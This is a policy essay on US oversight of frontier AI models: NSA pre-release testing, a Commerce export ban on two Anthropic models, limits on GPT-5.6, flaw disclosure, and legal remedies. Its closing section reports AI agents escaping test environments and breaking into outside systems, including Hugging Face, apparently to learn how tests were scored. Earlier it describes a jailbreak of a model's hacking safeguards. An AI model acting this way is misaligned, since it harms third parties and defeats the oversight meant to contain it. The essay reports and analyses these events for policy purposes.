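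Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development will qualify. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. The order sets no date for public release, although many summaries describe the period as 30 days before public release. Under a separate clause, CISA is to help bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, so the partners need not all be large companies.

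The order also states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This limit applies only to that section, so it leaves export controls and all other existing powers unchanged. A developer could not enforce it in court, because the order creates no rights against the government. Some critics call the result a licence in practice.

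### One model's path to release

Suppose a company is finishing a model called Heron, which has turned out to be very good at finding flaws in computer systems. The model and dates are invented, but the steps follow the order.

| Date in 2027 | Step | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The company asks whether Heron will be a covered frontier model | The company need not ask |
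| 25 January | The NSA finishes its tests and the Director designates Heron | No deadline for the decision, and no appeal |
| 1 February | The company gives the government access | The company may refuse |
| February | The two sides agree on, say, 80 trusted partners | Nobody has a casting vote |
| 3 March | The 30 days end and the partners receive Heron | No rule on what happens if officials want longer |
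| 14 April | The company releases Heron to the public | The company picks the date |

Heron reaches the public 93 days after the company's first enquiry, though the government had exclusive access for only 30 days. The partners have six weeks to find and repair flaws in their own systems, but the order does not guarantee them even one week.

If the company refuses access on 1 February, the order gives the NSA no means of taking the model, but the designation still stands. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote on X, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," Breaking Defense reported. The label imposes no duty by itself, but a bank or government buyer that heard about it might well ask why the company had kept the NSA out.

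### The 90 days in the May draft

Officials had considered something stricter. In early May the National Cyber Director's office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should do the testing. Later that month the White House had a draft order that allowed the government 90 days. Trump called off the signing a few hours before it was due to take place.

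David Sacks, who still advised the White House after stepping down as its AI chief, won most of the changes. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, he got the shorter window, kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory, and limited it to advanced models. He and Ryan Baasch, an economic official, also pressed for the clause that rules out a licence. Sacks argued that companies could comply with a 30-day window without delaying their releases.

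He is right if a company can spend those 30 days on work it had to do anyway, such as final safety checks. But if the partners then need more time, the release is still delayed. In Heron's case, a 90-day period starting from the same point would have kept the model from its partners until 2 May. The same six weeks for repairs would then have moved public release from 14 April to 13 June.

Thirty days is probably enough for testing, provided the testers make many attempts, but it is short for repairs. Security researchers customarily give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and a hospital may take months more to install the fix. The final order moved repairs to the partner stage and set no minimum length for that stage, so the time defenders get now depends on how long each company is willing to wait.

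### The framework the public cannot read

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials went through it the next day with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it.

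Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. They said it covers closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework apparently defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". It is also broader than the order, which is only about hacking. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, few employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, and they asked companies for versions as close as possible to those planned for release.

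The framework excludes open-weight models and reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The NSA can still download these models, but it loses the head start that the scheme is meant to provide, because attackers get them on the same day. The exclusion may still have been necessary to reach agreement, since the government was also worried about Chinese open models and Nvidia's chief executive, who champions open models, had met the president the week before.

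Officials had been reviewing models for weeks before they finished the framework. They worked closely with OpenAI before the public release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said it had given them its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror these reviews. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) counted roughly 100 organisations with early access by August and found no published criteria for choosing them. In the spring, the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to offer the Mythos preview to another 70 organisations, partly because it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them.

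Some of the secrecy is justified. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests for models, explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models learn from widely distributed tests, after which a good score means little. Attackers could also learn from a public benchmark which abilities the NSA fears most. De Mooy accepts that technical details should stay classified, but points out that for decades export rules specified which encryption key lengths needed a licence while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could likewise publish the categories of ability that lead to a designation, the maximum length of a review and the ways it can end. She also wants the government to stop holding a model back when the review period ends, unless it names the legal power it is using to do so.

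The secrecy also works against the government's aim. In Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), industry sources worried that firms that had not seen the terms might well not volunteer. Smaller developers were the least likely to have seen them, yet one of those developers could produce the next model with unexpected capabilities. Fortune (2026) found much of the industry still guessing at the thresholds and the list of trusted partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country "can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

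Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit and criticism from Protect Democracy, a watchdog group. A coalition from left and right also called for publication, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including whether a company in the scheme may still share a model with a foreign government. It seems the framework had still not been published by early December.

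### CAISI's own agreements

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, was testing unreleased models well before the order. OpenAI and Anthropic made voluntary arrangements with it under President Biden, and the agreements of May 2026 added three more developers. These agreements don't depend on an NSA designation, and they cover biological and chemical risks, which the order's cyber benchmark does not. Officials did not block releases under them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, though the reviews could influence when a model comes out.

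The order gave CAISI's parent, NIST, only a consulting role. About a week later, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, the Wall Street Journal reported. According to Gizmodo, this was apparently because officials feared that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked for the decision to be softened. In his letter of 26 June, Budd (2026) argued that CAISI's reports helped American researchers and that CAISI had used them to warn businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI.

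In the autumn the centre, now called CAISSI, wrote voluntary guidance on AI incidents with CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. It also helped Scale AI build a 600-question chemistry test, which Scale has used to evaluate about 30 frontier models. But Scale released the results, and it is a poor substitute for a public laboratory because it sells tests to the government and services to AI developers.

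### Telling the maker, or keeping the flaw

Suppose Heron finds an unknown flaw in a popular operating system during its 30 days with the government. The NSA could tell the maker, who would repair it for everybody. It could also keep the flaw secret and use it to read a foreign ministry's files, which would leave every American hospital running the same system exposed.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. The White House made the rules public in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one working day, and they have five working days to object to the first agency's proposal. If they disagree, the agencies have another seven working days to reach a compromise. If they fail, a board votes, with members from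 the Treasury, State, Justice, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, the Pentagon, the CIA and others. The losing side can appeal to the National Security Council. The board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence against how widely people use the product and how likely others are to find the flaw. Once a year, it reconsiders every flaw that is still secret.

The rules favour disclosure, but in the system's best-known failure, the NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret and used it for more than five years. Somebody obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted it online in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used the flaw in the WannaCry attack,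 which forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

Models like Mythos strain this process because they can find so many flaws. In fiscal 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, including ten it had previously reviewed and decided to keep secret. The number it still withholds is classified. Mythos could find thousands, and even 1,000 would be about 25 times the number disclosed that year. A board of senior officials cannot debate each one, so software or junior staff will have to sort them, and much will depend on what happens to a flaw by default.

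The rules exempt flaws that an agency holds under an agreement with a partner. The agency only has to list these flaws and report them to the board's chair. The June order requires nondisclosure terms to protect companies that hand over their models. If those terms also cover what a model finds while the NSA is using it, a flaw in another company's software might never be put to a vote. The order also mentions restrictions on "use", which could forbid intelligence work during the 30 days, but only people who have read the framework know whether they do.

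AI strengthens the case for disclosing flaws. A flaw is worth keeping secret only while nobody else has found it, and if Heron found it in February, anyone with access to Heron or a similar model could find it by summer. But an agency that knows a flaw will soon stop being useful also has a reason to use it quickly.

### The Treasury's clearinghouse

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure. The White House (2026) named it Gold Eagle. Its job is to keep these companies and operators from all scanning the same software, to confirm the flaws they find and to get the repairs out in a sensible order. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), it launched on 14 July, which was twelve days after the deadline. According to CyberScoop, the White House said that Gold Eagle was already receiving reports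 and setting priorities for patches, but it published no figures that would let anyone check this.

Putting the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in the Treasury makes some sense, because banks are frequent targets and already share warnings with the department. The Treasury also has little use for a secret flaw in a foreign government's computers. But the Pentagon supports the clearinghouse, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, and the order had the Treasury consult the NSA in forming it. A list of confirmed, unrepaired flaws in American infrastructure would interest any intelligence agency, and the same flaws usually exist in foreign networks. American Banker asked who will have access to the data and what they may do with it. The order sets no limit on passing reports to the NSA's intelligence side. It also doesn't make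 clear whether a flaw that a bank reports to Gold Eagle must go before the board that decides which flaws the government may keep secret.

Ropes & Gray warned that companies' reports could come out in a later lawsuit, though a 2015 law on sharing cyber information may protect companies that stay within its terms. If such concerns lead banks to hold back, the clearinghouse will have the least information about the flaws most important to its work.

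### The NSA as a user of Mythos

"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on 27 August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He spoke a week before OpenAI began releasing Astra, and did not say which companies were talking to the agency or whether any had given it an unreleased model. "Access" can mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or testing it against classified networks.

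The agency's use of Mythos was still experimental that month. Officials told the New York Times that it was using the model to test the defences of American military networks, and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Kosiba promised that people would "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. But surveillance law protects Americans' communications, and has little to do with whether the NSA tells Microsoft about a bug.

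Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during an export dispute between Anthropic and the administration. So the agency now has an interest in staying on good terms with the companies whose products it evaluates, and in getting those products early.

### Should the NSA lead?

The case for NSA testing is that the agency has knowledge no civilian body has. Its staff break into well-defended foreign networks, so they can tell whether a model that succeeds on a practice network would succeed on a real one. They also protect the government's most secret systems and need warning of new threats. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports that Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access. He wanted the Commerce Department involved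 too.

The NSA could have early access, though, without deciding which models are dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the Director both sets the standard and applies it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. Each designation also gives the NSA 30 days with a new model, so if the agency errs, it will probably designate too many. Foreign developers may hesitate to give their models to an American spy agency, as Ropes & Gray foresaw, and a civilian tester would at least reduce that problem.

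The federation wants the Pentagon to appoint outside research centres, such as MITRE or the Institute for Defense Analyses, to check the assessments. The agencies would still make the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The research centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure buildings and cleared staff. But they depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, and the computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which the federation names as a candidate, has done mathematical work for the NSA for decades. The centres would probably catch technical errors, but they are less likely to complain that the NSA is keeping too many flaws secret.

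It would be better for the NSA to run the tests and for a civilian official to make the designation and answer for it. The government would report any flaw found during the 30 days to the software's maker unless the board voted to keep it secret, and would publish the number kept secret. The NSA would lose some intelligence and might hold back its most sensitive tests, but it could still buy or borrow the same models for its own work, as it already does with Mythos.

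Encryption has since raised the same problem. On 2 December the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA announced that American AI companies had recently made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reported that the NSA also called them a "significant threat" to encryption. The next day, officials repeated the calmer assessment to the companies that had signed the September accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The discoveries are close to the blockbuster result that the NSA feared in 1982, but this time companies made them and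 told the government.

The three agencies did not name the affected systems, which is sensible if attackers could use the information before the systems were repaired. But the NSA also reads foreign messages, so it gains when foreigners keep using weak encryption. In 2006 NIST approved a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. In 2013 NIST advised against using the method, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. For now, a bank deciding whether to replace its encryption this month has to rely on what the agencies say.

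## Can the government stop a company from releasing a model?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used a letter to Anthropic, based on export law, to take two commercial AI models off the market within a few hours. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, and it agreed. The legal basis for the letter is doubtful, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

### The letter of 12 June

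Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations for cyber defence.

At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Commerce uses such letters to notify a single company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a rule. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, explains that Commerce had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world without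 a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) estimates that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. He also cited section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Such a risk might justify keeping the models from particular customers, but Lutnick's ban also covered Canadians and Danes. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*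 (2026) called a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

The ban covered foreign staff in Anthropic's own offices through the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to them as an export to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If an Indian engineer without US permanent residence opened the model's weights in San Francisco, the law would count that as an export to India. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a rule could prevent some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards from accessing the model.

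Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A customer in Ohio might have a French passport. Companies had also built the models into their own software, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a foreign employee could use Fable this way without logging in to Anthropic's service. The ban on foreign users therefore cut off Americans too, including parts of the NSA.

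### What prompted the letter

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reported that he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments.

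Anthropic and the administration's allies disagree about how serious the problem was. David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and that the company refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had turned up minor, already known flaws. It later tested other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration, which would mean that withdrawing Fable took little away from attackers.

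But these tests don't fully resolve the government's concern. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so a bypass that worked on every kind of request would give any paying customer the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for selected defenders. Even if the flaws in the Amazon report were trivial, officials could reasonably see it as a warning that the safeguards might fail more badly next time. Anthropic said testers had spent thousands of hours looking for such a bypass without finding one, though it expected that somebody eventually would.

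Kessler's account also has a gap. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, it is hard to see which government evaluation justified the ban, and Commerce has not published one.

### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, although it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. Officials evidently cared more about who used a model than about which version it was. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned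 worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and significant computing power for government research. Commerce lifted the controls after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had already let the government test its models for nearly two years, and early access was voluntary under Executive Order 14409, but the company made these larger promises while Commerce was keeping its best product off the market.

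### GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one in charge of cyber policy and the other of science and technology, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June. It started with 20 partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026), and Altman told employees that the government was approving customers one by one.

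OpenAI criticized the limit in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), calling it a short-term step and arguing that such a process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users. The company had rated Sol, the strongest version of GPT‑5.6, below the "Critical" level on its own cyber-risk scale. Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not independently built a complete working attack.

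CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this: "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials, but didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the delay made GPT-5.6 safer.

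### Is using a hosted model an export?

Fable and GPT-5.6 are hosted models, which run on computers that the developer controls or rents. Customers send requests over the internet and get answers back, but they never receive the weights. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might be trying to control:

| What Commerce would control | Whom it would affect | How well export law fits |
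|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Foreign staff who handle them, and anyone who receives a copy | Best |
| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who obtain them | Arguable |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Poor |

Lutnick's letter applied to any use of the models, and Commerce's case for controlling use is its weakest. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that using software on a remote server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. House members presumably thought existing law did not cover remote use, although Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

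Commerce's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, without seeing the weights. In distillation, a developer asks someone else's model a huge number of questions and trains its own on the answers. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the code computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code a release of technology, the possibility of distillation probably does not make a chatbot's answers one either.

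The narrower theories also have problems. Under the regulations, "technology" is information required to develop, produce or use another item. An answer containing attack code might qualify, but Lutnick did not say which controlled items the models would help anyone develop or use. The Biden administration gave the government a clearer basis for controlling weights in January 2025 by putting them on the control list, but Trump's Commerce Department abandoned that rule a few months later.

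So Commerce had its best legal claim over the foreign engineers at Anthropic who worked with the weights, and a weak one over the foreign customers it was worried about. It could improve its position by publishing a control specifying which abilities require a licence. Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary category that the regulations already provide for new technologies. Every developer would then know the threshold in advance, and the department would have to apply it to OpenAI and Google too.

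Commerce may also have skipped the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed it. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether Commerce had tested rival models against the same standard. Kessler told the House committee in July that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences. That explains the department's practice but does not establish whether it satisfied the statute.

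### What a court could do about such a letter

Companies usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from that review. A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers. But the Supreme Court stressed in 2025 that courts seldom accept the second argument, which requires showing that the agency did something a statute clearly forbids. A judge who thinks Commerce misread the word "export" might therefore still let the letter stand.

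Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, did sue. It employs developers in Canada who lost access to Fable. The Next Web (2026) reported that on 23 June Legion asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. In the complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion stressed that Anthropic "took no independent action" against it and had only obeyed the government. This matters because Legion has to show that the government caused its loss.

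A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls, which left the judge with little to undo. Courts sometimes continue with such a case if the agency could easily repeat its action, but there seems to have been no ruling by early December. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, an essay published by Just Security soon after the June order, predicted that the courts would immediately block any licensing scheme without a plausible basis in statute. Lutnick did cite a statute, but his ban ended before a court had to decide whether that statute was a sufficient basis for it.

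Legion also made a free-speech argument, based on a law that stops presidents from using emergency economic powers to block "informational materials" such as books and films. But Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such exception. A claim under the First Amendment itself would be stronger from an American, because foreigners abroad generally cannot invoke it. An American user could argue that the government had cut him off from information and from a tool he used for writing. The government would reply that it had banned only foreigners, and that it was not to blame for Anthropic's inability to identify them.

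The encryption cases of the 1990s would help such a user. In Bernstein's case, Judge Fletcher objected to licensing rules that gave officials unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and kept rejected applicants out of court. Lutnick's letter came with no published criteria for granting a licence, and the 2018 act rules out the usual way to challenge a decision in court. However, Bernstein wanted to publish source code he had written for other people to read, and a court may see a hosted model more as a service than as a publication.

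Anthropic might also have claimed retaliation, since it was already fighting the supply chain risk designation and Hegseth publicly celebrated the export ban. When Judge Lin struck down the Pentagon's measures in August, she wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). But retaliation would be harder to prove against Commerce than against the Pentagon, where an official had complained in writing about Anthropic's statements to the press. Commerce acted after receiving a technical report from one of Anthropic's own partners, and it lifted the ban within three weeks.

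### Voluntary cooperation or a licence?

Critics on the right and left called the result de facto licensing, meaning that companies wait for approval before releasing a model even though no law requires it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, complained that nobody knew the requirements, apparently including the administration. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step had created one.

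The administration maintains that companies decide for themselves when to release a model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also described its own delay as voluntary. OpenAI received no export letter, and the executive order states that it creates no mandatory licence. The leading developers may also have their own reasons to cooperate. The Just Security essay argues that they benefit from being insiders because they can help write the rules that smaller competitors will have to follow.

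Even so, the critics are right about GPT-5.6. Altman had publicly called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch, so the government's request changed what the company did. Commerce had also just shut down the best models of OpenAI's main competitor. In July Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, what would make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's procedure. A company that hears this from him will not feel free to refuse.

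In some ways this arrangement is worse for companies than a formal licence. A licensing agency has to say what an applicant must submit, and the applicant can appeal a refusal. OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no formal decision to challenge. The arrangement also gives the government little certainty, because compliance depends on a company's fear of what officials might do.

Outsiders cannot tell how much of the staging of later releases is the government's doing, because the framework that officials finished in August is secret. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September, but it had rated that model Critical for cyber risk and had its own reasons to be careful. Anthropic now sells Claude Fable 5.2, a later version of the model that Commerce shut off, to individuals and businesses. Commerce does not seem to have sent another such letter about a model. Officials may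 have had no reason to send one, or the threat of one may be enough.

### The case for an emergency power

There is a strong case for giving the government some power to act quickly. If a model on general sale gave any customer a reliable way to attack hospitals, the government could not spend months consulting the public on a rule. A voluntary scheme would not stop a company that put sales first, as Sacks accused Anthropic of doing. A senior official defended Lutnick to Axios on similar grounds, saying he was "fixing a problem". Even companies and critics that objected to the letter accept part of this argument. Days before he received the letter, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and the Center for American Progress thinks Congress may need to let presidents restrict a model temporarily.

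The free-market R Street Institute doubts that export controls can work on software at all. In an essay on what it calls the Fable fiasco, it argues that they need physical chokepoints, such as crates with serial numbers that inspectors can track. This is a good objection for downloadable models, but the developer's control over its servers is a chokepoint for a hosted model. Anthropic turned off both models before midnight. Lutnick's ban was easy to enforce, and its main defect was that it affected far more people than he had reason to fear.

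Before using such a power, officials should have to show what a bypass adds to the tools attackers already have. Anthropic is drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would rate a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same. But a developer should not make the final decision on the score, because it loses money whenever its product is withdrawn.

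Congress could let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model for 14 days if he gives the company written reasons, and require a judge's approval for a longer suspension. Under such a law, Anthropic would have learned on the first day what it was accused of, and the government would have had two weeks to test the claim that other models could do the same. Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism, which a judge could provide better than a negotiation with Lutnick. The Center for American Progress calls two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts at such a law.

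A government power to withdraw a model after release would work only on hosted models. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, a letter three days later would have come too late to withdraw them.

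## What does the government do when a company's AI breaks into other systems?

Withdrawing models from sale does not prevent damage from models that their developers are still testing. Such damage occurred repeatedly in 2026, when AI agents from several companies got into strangers' computer systems. Agents are models connected to software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. No federal law clearly specified whom the companies had to inform, and no official clearly had the power to make them stop.

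### The 2026 break-ins

The best-documented case involves OpenAI. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in one of its hacking tests escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

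Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during tests that went back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported at the time. Anthropic's test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, although Anthropic had told the models that they were in an offline simulation. One model also published a malicious software package, which a security company and 14 other systems installed. These details come partly from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, which also gives the longest delays:

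| Incident | Who made it known | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face reported an intruder, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents | 7 days from the end of the attack until OpenAI knew |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations, from April | Anthropic | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Google's Gemini at three companies, May | Google confirmed it | About four months |
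| OpenAI's agents at the Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI told Australia | 84 days |
| False tip from an Anthropic model to Philadelphia police, 18 July | Anthropic | 72 days before anyone noticed |
| OpenAI's agents probing US government sites, summer | OpenAI | Disclosed in late September |

The Australian portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance. In the last case, OpenAI itself decided to pause training of its latest models, and did so within hours of the disclosure, according to the Associated Press.

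Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or tests, and about half reached an outside party. The Mitiga co-founder counts more than 80, though his firm benefits commercially if the threat looks large. Companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

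It is hard to tell from public accounts when the US government learned of each incident or which agency, if any, took charge. The clearest federal reaction came in October, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. A new White House task force warned the companies about late reporting, months after the summer's break-ins.

### Why nobody was in charge

Most laws on reporting cyber incidents require the organisation that was attacked to report. A hospital may have to report an intrusion, but the company whose software intruded usually does not. California has gone further than Congress with a law, in effect since January 2026, that gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. However, the law's definition of such an incident largely covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would probably exclude a case where an agent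 gets into a health insurance portal and hurts nobody.

President Trump has argued that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI, as Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reported. That works when a criminal tells a model to rob a bank, but the main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and at Hugging Face no person seems to have intended the break-in. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced an AI task force to coordinate prosecutions and civil cases. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its founding memo, which refers to foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. Prosecutors might still charge a company that knew its controls were failing and carried on.

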